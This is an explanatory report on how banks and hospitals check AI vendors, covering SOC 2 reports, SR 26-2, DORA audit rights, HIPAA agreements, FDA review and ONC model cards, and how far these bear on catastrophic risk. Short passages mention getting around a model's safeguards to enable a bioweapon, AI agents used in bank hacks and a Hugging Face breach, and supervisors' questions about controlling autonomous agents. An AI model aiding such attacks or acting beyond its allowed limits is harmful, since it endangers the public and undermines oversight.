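# How enterprise AI vendors assure banks and hospitals that their systems are safe, and whether the same practices work for catastrophic risk

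## What are banks and hospitals buying, and who answers for it?

Enterprise AI vendors are companies that sell AI models, or products that run on them, to organisations under commercial or negotiated terms. Banks and hospitals are difficult customers because they answer to regulators for what happens to the people they serve. A bank that uses a language model on mortgage applications may have to show an examiner that the tool is sound. The bank rarely knows enough to do this alone, since one outside company trained the model and another built the product, so it asks the vendor for proof. The vendor sends technical documents, an accountant's report, perhaps a certificate or two, and a contract that includes promises. Such proof is called assurance, which means evidence, usually from someone other than the maker, that a claim about a system or company is true.

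Some of the companies that supply the models also train the most capable AI systems, and many researchers worry that such systems could do harm on a scale that no bank or hospital contract is written to cover.

### From the model to the patient

A mid-sized bank might buy an AI assistant for its loan files. A mortgage file can contain hundreds of pages of payslips, tax returns, bank statements and appraisals. The assistant extracts the income and debt figures, flags missing documents and drafts a summary for the loan officer, who decides whether to approve the loan.

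Several firms help provide that product. A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trained the language model. A cloud platform, such as AWS or Microsoft's Azure, runs the model on its servers and rents out access. An application vendor writes the software around the model, which consists of the standing instructions to the model, the link to the bank's document store and the loan officer's screen. The bank decides which loans the tool is used for and who checks the output. The loan applicant has a contract only with the bank and may never learn that a model processed her tax return.

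Clinical note-writing software reaches hospitals through a similar chain. It records a conversation at the bedside or in the consulting room and drafts the entry for the medical record, which the clinician corrects and signs. One example is Chart with Art, from Epic, a company best known for electronic health records. Mount Sinai Medical Center was the first health system in Florida to launch it for inpatient nurses, according to *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic’s Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing* (Pennic, 2026).

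Both products can fail in ordinary ways. The assistant might misread a self-employed applicant's income, leading the bank to reject a creditworthy borrower. The note writer might drop the word "no" from "no history of seizures", leading the next doctor to prescribe as if the patient had a history of seizures.

The sellers in these chains fall roughly into four types. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the most capable level, and all three have enterprise products. Microsoft and AWS are cloud platforms. IBM, Cohere, Writer and AI21 also train their own models, but mainly for sale to organisations. Application vendors include Epic and UiPath, which sells software for automating office work.

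Customers that pay more get more contractual protection, according to two lawyers, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, who described the market around the end of 2024 for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers offered standard terms to individuals and small businesses, enterprise terms to larger ones, and negotiated deals only to the very largest. Protection also depends on which company in the supply chain the customer buys from. Microsoft promised users of its paid Azure OpenAI service that OpenAI would not get their prompts, so a bank buying the service could use OpenAI's model without giving OpenAI its loan files.

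In practice, some vendors fit more than one type. Microsoft, a cloud company, also sells its own clinical assistant, Dragon Copilot, and is testing the nursing version beyond general medical and surgical wards (Bruce, 2026, *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units*). Abridge, which became known for note writing, has moved into insurance claims and nursing work and uses custom models from the chip maker NVIDIA (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*).

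Vendor chains are also getting longer. In October 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets its AI agents fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). A hospital that had satisfied itself about Epic now has to consider those companies too. It can still leave a feature switched off. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

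### Who answers for a mistake

When the loan-file assistant gets an applicant's income wrong, the bank's regulator holds the bank responsible. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies in 2023, says that hiring an outside firm "does not diminish" a US bank's responsibility to operate soundly and within the law. The guidance is not binding, but the bank's underlying duties are. The examination manual of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, instructs examiners to evaluate outsourced activities as though the bank had performed them itself.

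European law is blunter. Under Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, financial firms that use outside technology services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for their legal obligations. A telecoms company selling IT services to a financial firm questioned whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms and requests for information, since it was already subject to the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA's *3501* (2026), a published answer from the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, rejected that argument. The financial firm cannot delegate its responsibility and must get the required terms into the contract, even if another law also covers the vendor.

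For American hospitals, the rule is in *42 CFR 482.12*, a regulation that sets conditions for taking part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. It makes a hospital's governing body responsible for services in the hospital, whether or not a contractor provides them. Contractors must work in a way that lets the hospital meet its own conditions. The drafters had services such as telemedicine in mind, so applying the rule to an AI note writer takes some interpretation, but not much, because the note goes into the hospital's record under the signature of the hospital's clinician.

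In September 2026, US bank regulators proposed a shorter and less prescriptive version of their third-party risk management guidance, and they are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The draft drops many of the 2023 lists of things to check and gives more weight to a bank's own judgement. It would keep the central rule that banks are liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

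Contracts, like regulation, leave responsibility with the bank. Charkoudian and Tene noted in their IAPP article that vendors often disclaim any warranty that a model's output is accurate, and may warn customers not to rely on it without checking.

It also knows the least about the product. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. Regulators have a similar complaint about an older kind of supplier, the core service providers that run banks' basic account systems. In September, the agencies said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026).

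This gap between responsibility and knowledge creates the market for assurance. A small bank can't retrain a language model to see how it works, and a developer won't open its laboratory to thousands of customers. Under the 2023 guidance, if a vendor cannot or will not share what a bank asks for, the bank should record the limitation and may look for alternative information, add its own controls or choose another supplier. Much of what vendors provide is this alternative information, which they prepare once and give to every buyer who asks.

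### The words for the evidence

Suppose the bank's risk officer opens the folder from the loan-assistant vendor. Part of it is documentation, which the vendor or the model developer wrote about its own product. That might include a model card, which is a short statement of what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and its known limits. Documentation can be detailed and honest, but nobody outside the company has vouched for it.

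In an attestation, the vendor's managers make a written claim, and an independent professional, usually an accountant, examines it and signs an opinion. In a certification, an outside body formally states that a company or product meets a written standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, is working with trade groups on an independent organisation that would help certify whether bank vendors meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

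An audit is an inspection in which somebody compares records, systems or results with a set of criteria. A certificate is usually based on some kind of audit, and a bank may also negotiate the right to send in its own auditors.

The term "assurance" has no settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks the accuracy of a company's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. The paper treats AI audits as mostly retrospective searches for failures in a finished system, while assurance covers the system's whole life and is meant to improve it. Buyers and sellers rarely use the terms this carefully, and much of what they call assurance is a check of paperwork on a particular date.

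Indemnities and insurance determine who pays after something goes wrong. With an indemnity, the vendor promises to defend the bank against certain legal claims and pay what they cost. With insurance, a separate company takes a premium and pays for the losses that the policy describes. Neither is evidence that the assistant reads tax returns correctly, although a vendor's refusal to give an indemnity might make a buyer wonder. The bank also remains responsible under either arrangement. The FDIC manual says that a bank may properly use indemnities to reduce its risk, but that they don't insulate it from its duties under consumer protection and fair lending law.

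### What a SOC 2 report covers

Buyers most routinely ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It is an independent accounting firm's attestation about a service company's controls, the rules and mechanisms that determine, for example, who can log in to a server or who must approve a software change. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The process ends in an examination report rather than a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, although companies often say they are "SOC 2 certified".

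A SOC 2 report can cover five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Only security is compulsory (Pierce, 2026, *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, and buyers generally prefer it.

Companies usually share these reports in confidence, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its own. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform where it runs its tests, and covers only security. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025.

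That opinion holds only if the controls operated effectively, which a Type 1 examination doesn't test, and if Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform, applied the controls that METR's design depends on. The auditor did not examine Amazon. METR's own managers wrote the description of the system, chose the criteria and identified the risks. The examination covered the production platform but not developers' sandboxes or other non-production accounts. All of this is normal for the format, but a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss most of it.

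For a buyer of AI, the more important omission is usually processing integrity, which the accounting firm Baker Tilly defines as system processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. This category is closest to what a hospital wants to know about its note writer, but a vendor can leave it out. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, has a Type 2 report that covers security, availability and confidentiality but not processing integrity or privacy.

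Adding the category might help less than it seems. A SOC 2 auditor examines controls against the commitments the company has made to its customers. If the vendor has disclaimed the accuracy of its model's output, it has made no commitment on the point that worries the hospital, and the auditor has little to measure against. A clean report is decent evidence that outsiders can't easily get at the patient's record, but the hospital has to find another way to check that the record is right.

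### Harm to people who bought nothing

When the note writer drops a word, one patient is harmed and one hospital is responsible. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI. If a later version of the model behind the loan-file assistant could guide a person with modest training through making and spreading a dangerous virus, someone who got around its safeguards or stole a copy could kill millions of people. Hardly any of the victims would be the developer's customers, and the assistant might have been processing tax returns without a mistake the whole time.

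The theft could also happen while the model was still in testing, before any buyer had sent a questionnaire. Some developers have their own rules for such dangers, called frontier safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Banks and hospitals did not ask for these rules, which are separate from the folder that the risk officer receives.

Some security checks done for a bank can also matter to everyone else. The same login controls may protect both a model and the bank's loan files from theft, so an accountant who tests them for the bank also learns something about how well the model is protected. How much the accountant learns depends on which systems the company included in the audit. A frontier developer that included only production systems, as METR did, could leave out the machines on which it trains and tests unreleased models. METR exists to study catastrophic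 risk, but its audit report has no finding on whether it judges that risk well, because nobody hired the auditor to check. Vendors and their auditors produce a great deal of evidence for AI buyers, but it is still unclear how much of that evidence bears on harm to everyone else.

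## How does a bank check an AI vendor?

Banks used mathematical models to price loans and spot fraud for decades before they began buying language models. They check such models through a process called model risk management, which American regulators set out in 2011 in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

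The new text excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. It therefore doesn't formally cover the loan-file assistant. A bank that already has a model risk department will probably send the assistant there anyway, because the department's methods are the closest thing the bank has to a test.

### Checking a model the bank can't open

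The bank starts with an inventory of the models it is developing or using. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a good inventory holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. An entry with only the assistant's product name would be nearly useless, because the bank needs to know which language model and version the product runs on, which cloud company hosts it, who in the bank is responsible for it and what loan officers may use it for. The underlying model matters because the agencies treat dependencies among models as a source of risk. If the assistant, the fraud desk's summariser and the customer chatbot come from three vendors that use the same language model, one bad update could degrade all three at once.

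Next, the bank decides how closely to examine each model. Under SR 26-2, this depends on the model's materiality and its inherent risk. Materiality combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model is used for. As for purpose, a model that helps the bank manage its financial risks or meet regulatory requirements generally ranks as riskier. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list and monitor it.

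A bank should probably put the assistant in a high tier for mortgages, because the income and debt figures in its summary largely determine whether an applicant qualifies. The vendor may argue for a low tier, since the product only drafts the summary and a human decides. But if loan officers stop opening the tax returns, the assistant is in effect setting those figures. The bank could put the same product in a low tier for summarising internal memos. In a November framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) similarly suggested classifying AI by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. By that measure, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

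The next step is validation, a test of whether the model performs as expected and where its limits are. A bank normally validates a model before first use, but if the business need is urgent, it may use the model before validating it, with tighter limits on use or closer monitoring. SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To judge the conceptual soundness of an ordinary credit-scoring model, the validator reads the equations, asks why each variable is there and examines the data behind it. She can't do this with the assistant, because the developer withholds the weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output) and usually the training data too. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but say the same principles still apply. When a review of the theory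 isn't practical, they also accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models. Having the weights would be of limited help, because nobody can tell from reading them how the model will handle an unusual tax return.

So the validator studies the product around the model. She checks whether the assistant shows the page each figure came from, whether ordinary software or the language model does the addition, and whether an illegible scan produces a blank or a guess. She can also run the same files through a rival product and look into every disagreement. From these checks she can judge whether the vendor built the product sensibly, but she can't learn why the model reads most payslips correctly, so she can't predict which ones it will misread.

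Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what turned out to be true. The bank is in a stronger position here because it has thousands of closed loan files in which underwriters have already established the applicant's income. Suppose the validator runs 300 of them through the assistant and finds no wrong income figure. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant gets fewer than one file in a hundred wrong, as long as the old files resemble the new ones. To be as confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 files without an error.

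The average can also hide a bad result for a particular group. If only 24 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, the assistant could make no errors in the test and still have an error rate of up to about 12% for them, and it is most likely to misread their returns. A careful validator would collect extra files from self-employed applicants. The drafted summary is harder to score than the figures because it has no single right answer and its worst mistake may be an omission, so people have to check a sample of summaries against the full files.

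After launch, the bank monitors the assistant by repeating these checks. A traditional model goes wrong mostly because conditions change, for example when interest rates jump. The assistant itself can also change, because the developer retires a model version or the application vendor rewrites the assistant's standing instructions. The bank can rerun a fixed set of test files after every change, but only if it knows about the change, so the contract should require notice. It can also track how often loan officers correct the assistant's figures. A falling correction rate could mean that the assistant has improved or that the officers have stopped checking them.

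The agencies also expect "effective challenge" at every stage, meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. For the assistant, that might be an analyst outside the mortgage business who can block the launch. She could have an in-house model's developers fix a flaw, but with a rented language model she can usually only restrict its use, add a manual check or reject it. She might sensibly require a person to work out every self-employed applicant's income separately.

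### What changed on 17 April 2026

The text of SR 11-7 was more demanding than that of SR 26-2. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, annual approval of the bank's model policies by the board or its delegate, and validators with real independence. It also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. SR 26-2 sets no timetable for validation, and in it the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank arranges its departments.

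The guidance on vendor models also became lighter. Previously, banks were supposed to get evidence from the vendor about how it had developed a model, validate the model independently and have a contingency plan in case the vendor failed them. SR 26-2 still describes validating vendor products as important, but it defines good practice mainly as understanding the model and monitoring its results. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it doesn't explicitly call for contingency plans.

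The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is also relevant to smaller banks if their models are unusually numerous or complex, or if they do business beyond ordinary community banking. Previously, only the FDIC had set a size threshold, at $1 billion. The mid-sized bank with the loan-file assistant could easily fall below the new threshold.

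Failure to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 wasn't binding either, but it referred to supervisory expectations so often that banks were unsure what would happen if they ignored it. A footnote in SR 26-2 preserves the agencies' power to act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner can still object to damage, or to a practice that threatens it, but not to a missing validation report alone.

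Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older kinds of machine learning, such as a program that scores transactions for fraud, remain in scope. If the assistant extracts a loan applicant's income and the bank's own credit-scoring model uses that number, the scoring model is in scope, and the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk. The person who validates the scoring model therefore has good reason to ask how accurate the assistant is, even though the assistant itself is out of scope.

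### What still applies to generative AI

SR 26-2 leaves it to a bank's general risk management to determine the right controls for any tool the guidance excludes. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative AI, though excluded, is still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The bank must operate safely and soundly, supervise its vendors and comply with lending law. It must also give specific reasons to any applicant it turns down, and it would not want to tell an applicant that its software misread their tax return.

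The agencies also promised to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, said a request for information would come "in the near future". The request was still only planned in mid-June, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Such a request wouldn't create any rules, although it often comes before them.

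The OCC has since given its own examiners guidance in *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework that classifies AI by consequences, which it published on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and the agency wrote it with the help of AI.

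The framework partly fills the gap left by the April footnote. The OCC considers some principles of model risk management useful for generative AI, but would let banks adapt the frequency, extent and independence of their testing. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), relevant factors include how quickly the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether it relies on a model that an outside company keeps updating. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. It still gives banks a fair idea of what an examiner might ask.

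State regulators have a similar tool. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that these regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Many of those banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the state playbook may affect more AI purchases than SR 26-2 does.

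### The right to audit

A bank can run its own tests on the assistant, but they won't show who at the vendor can access the bank's loan files or whether the vendor fixes security holes promptly. To learn that, the bank needs information from inside the vendor, which it traditionally gets through a contractual right to audit.

In the United States, banks check AI vendors by following regulators' guidance and negotiating contract terms. The 2023 interagency guidance on third parties covers the vendor relationship from planning and selection through contracting, monitoring and termination, and calls for more care when the vendor supports a critical activity. Its suggested contract terms include a right to audit the vendor and have problems fixed, and regular independent audits that extend to relevant subcontractors. Regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks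 under the Bank Service Company Act. It is less clear how far that power would extend to a model developer that supplies the vendor but has no contract with the bank.

A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get what the guidance suggests. The agencies' September proposal on core service providers concerns account systems, but a small bank buying an AI product faces much the same problem, because the supplier is large, offers standard terms and is costly to replace if talks fail. The same month, the agencies proposed dropping many of the 2023 checklists. That would reduce paperwork, but small banks could lose the ability to point to a regulator's list when a vendor refuses to answer.

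In the EU, Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function to give the bank, any auditor it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They may take copies of important documents on site. If an inspection would affect the rights of the vendor's other customers, the bank and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance.

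The contract must also provide for exit, with a transition period in which the vendor keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. If the product is built on a language model, the bank can move its loan files to a new vendor in a few days, but the new model will make different mistakes, so the validator has to start again. A realistic exit plan includes time for the new validation, or a way to process mortgages by hand in the meantime.

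Large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google have responded to these demands with standard contract addenda that give financial customers and their supervisors audit and access rights. A bank that buys directly from a model developer has to check whether the developer's terms grant equivalent rights, and whether those rights cover the model service itself or only the systems that store customer data.

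Even so, banks seldom use their right to audit. An audit of a large technology company takes weeks of specialists' time, and the bank usually pays. The vendor also has to protect other customers whose data sits on the same machines, which limits where an auditor can go. If thousands of customers all sent inspectors, the vendor would have little time for other work. An inspector could examine access logs, records of software changes and the vendor's test reports, but would learn little about how the model reads a tax return, for which the validator's 300 old files are better evidence.

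Most banks settle for the vendor's SOC 2 report, its certificates, a summary of its security tests and answers to a long questionnaire. The right to audit is still useful to a bank that never conducts an audit, because after a break-in the bank can cite it to demand documents that the vendor would rather not share.

European banks can also use a middle option, the pooled audit, in which several customers of the same vendor send one team and share the findings and the bill. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of banks and insurers, has inspected large cloud companies this way. The European Commission's detailed rules under DORA allow pooled audits for critical functions, alongside certificates and reports that the vendor supplies, but a bank may not rely on the certificates and reports alone over time. Pooled audits make particular sense for AI products because very few banks employ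 people who could question a model developer's engineers on equal terms.

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise some suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, using the registers of contracts that financial firms must keep. A lead overseer can demand information from these companies, inspect them, issue recommendations, and fine any that refuse to cooperate with an inspection. A company doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort supervisors can make banks stop using it.

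Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 19. The list did include IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so oversight reached some companies that train models and the main companies that host other developers' models. If a European bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the authorities directly supervise Microsoft, not OpenAI. The overseer judges whether Microsoft manages the technology risks it poses to financial firms, including outages and break-ins, which is very different from reviewing how OpenAI trained or tested the model. The authorities update the list every year and could add a developer that sold directly to enough banks.

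### What supervisors asked banks in 2026

With few rules specific to generative AI, US supervisors have relied on asking banks questions. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that by June the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their AI use in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked how banks oversee vendors, which subcontractors those vendors use, how banks protect client data, what they would do if a system failed and whether they had "kill switches". One source said that AI now comes up in every bank examination.

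A bank with a decent inventory could answer most of these questions about the loan-file assistant in an afternoon. It could also shut the assistant off easily by blocking access. Loan officers would then have a harder time working without it, especially if the bank has cut the staff who used to read the files.

By October the questions had moved towards autonomous systems and cyberattacks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators wanted to know whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, deploy AI agents in cyber defence and can control increasingly autonomous systems. *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, adds that supervisors asked whether banks set clear limits on what a system may do, how they monitor and approve its actions, and whether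 they can reconstruct its decisions afterwards. It describes the questioning as mainly information gathering, with no binding new rules so far.

Recent events help explain the change. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, reported that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. OpenAI's agents had been involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of worries about major damage to banking and markets within six months.

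Vendors get these questions second-hand, when banks add them to their next questionnaire. An application vendor can explain how to switch its product off, but if a bank asks whether an attacker could turn the underlying model against the bank, the vendor has to pass the question to the model's developer or repeat what the developer has published.

### Does flexible guidance leave a gap?

The industry's case for the April changes is based largely on experience with the old guidance, SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes industry feedback and OCC comments that examiners and banks had come to apply SR 11-7 more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. Banks spent heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation. An annual review of a trivial model takes time from specialists who could be testing an important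 one, and a small bank may have no such specialists.

Another argument for excluding generative AI is that any detailed standard written in April 2026 would have described systems that developers had replaced by the end of the year. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, reads the exclusion as a response to technology that changes too fast for a fixed framework. It adds that SR 11-7 guarded against the use of bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

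Critics reply that the agencies have left the hardest problems to the banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this point about agentic AI in particular. In a report this spring, the OCC itself acknowledged that advanced AI is hard to explain and that methods for validating it are unsettled, while noting that banks may expand its use in material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance this year, and in September a group of state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, as reported by Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking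 Committee objects to related policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

The argument from timing is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to leave out general principles, which don't depend on the technology. The principles of keeping a list, testing before use and letting someone independent object applied to the loan-file assistant with little difficulty, and the OCC's November framework includes several of them again as suggestions.

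The gap in guidance for generative AI probably most affects what banks can get from vendors. Under SR 11-7, a bank could tell a reluctant vendor that its regulator expected evidence of how the model was developed. For a generative product, it now has to ask largely without that backing. JPMorgan is large enough to expect an answer, but a bank with $5 billion in assets will more often get the vendor's standard documents. The smaller bank's best protection is to test the product on its own files before signing.

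## How does a hospital check an AI vendor?

American hospitals have no equivalent of the model risk guidance that federal regulators wrote for banks. A hospital buying an AI note writer relies instead on laws written for other purposes. Privacy law requires a contract with the vendor about patient data. Device law requires a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the product counts as a medical device. Until 28 December 2026, the certification rules for health record software also require a written description of some predictive tools. Most AI note writers come with only the privacy contract.

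### The privacy contract

The vendor of a note writer receives recordings of patients talking to their doctors and nurses, so the hospital can't lawfully use the product without a business associate agreement. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a business associate is an outside company that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital. HIPAA's regulations require the agreement to state what the vendor may do with the information. The vendor must also agree to protect the information, to report breaches and any use the contract doesn't allow, and to return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if that is feasible. It must also give the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which can fine business associates directly, access to its relevant records.

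These duties extend to any subcontractor that handles the data. If the note writer's vendor sends recordings to a cloud platform, the vendor needs a similar agreement with the platform, and the platform needs one with any model developer it passes the recordings to. A hospital can check this by asking which companies receive patient information and whether each has signed an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic sign such agreements for some of their business services but not for consumer accounts, so a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account is not covered by one.

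The agreement covers little besides privacy and security. HIPAA's security rule requires the vendor to protect the "integrity" of electronic records, but this means only that nobody may alter or destroy them without authority. If the note writer drops the "no" from "no history of seizures", no breach has occurred, and the vendor may have met every term of the contract. HHS doesn't certify products as HIPAA compliant, so a "HIPAA certified" badge on a vendor's website comes from a private company.

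### When the FDA reviews the product

Software that looks for bleeding in a brain scan is a medical device, and its maker generally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary, in which a hospital can often find how many scans the company tested the software on and how frequently it was right. The summary may include much less information about the patients who were scanned. The FDA can also agree in advance to a company's plan for later changes, which lets the company retrain the model within set limits without a new application.

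In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the FDA's authority, including most software that stores records or handles administration. It also exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. Tools with the same purpose can differ in whether the FDA has authorised them. In April 2024 the FDA authorised an AI tool from Prenosis that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By then, hundreds of hospitals had spent years using Epic's sepsis model, which had no FDA authorisation.

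Most AI note writers stay outside device regulation because their makers describe their intended use as drafting notes for a clinician to check. If a vendor adds suggested diagnoses or drug orders, the product moves closer to being regulated as a device, so a hospital should ask about its regulatory status whenever a new feature arrives. The FDA has not settled its approach to such products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

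### The federal model card

For a short time, a programme that certifies health record software gave hospitals better information about some tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the programme. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records. Nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, according to an ONC report cited in a letter to HHS from the California Department of Justice (2026).

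In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that covered predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes these as tools that support decisions by applying relationships learned from training data. Developers of certified software didn't have to offer such tools, but if they did, they had to give users 31 facts about each one. ONC called these facts source attributes, and many people called the list a model card.

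For a sepsis alert, the card would list its developer and funder, its output, the intended patients and the uses the developer advised against. It would also cover the alert's training data, validation, measured performance and monitoring plan. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, adds that developers had to disclose whether the tool used certain demographic data or data on patients' social circumstances. They had until 31 December 2024 to provide all this in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. They also had to manage each tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

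The rule set no minimum accuracy. A developer could comply with a card that honestly described a poor tool, and for some attributes, such as results on outside data, it could state that it had none. A hospital also did not get a card for a sepsis alert it had bought separately from another company. A tool that drafts notes would often have fallen outside the rule even when it came with the record software, because drafting a note is not obviously the same as supporting a decision.

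ONC promoted the cards at first. Its December 2024 leaflet, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" On 29 December 2025, the government published a proposal to abolish the cards.

### Why ONC withdrew the card

ONC released the final version of that proposal, called HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The rule keeps a reduced version of the decision support criterion. Developers no longer have to display source attributes for predictive tools, manage the tools' risks under the programme or regularly review how they manage those risks, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The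 rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Politics and the burden on developers prompted the proposal. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) noted that ONC had based the original requirements partly on two executive orders about AI and equity, which President Trump had since revoked. Developers had also complained that their software had to support predictive tools that used any item on a federal list of standard health data, even items hardly any tool would need, such as the type of a patient's phone number.

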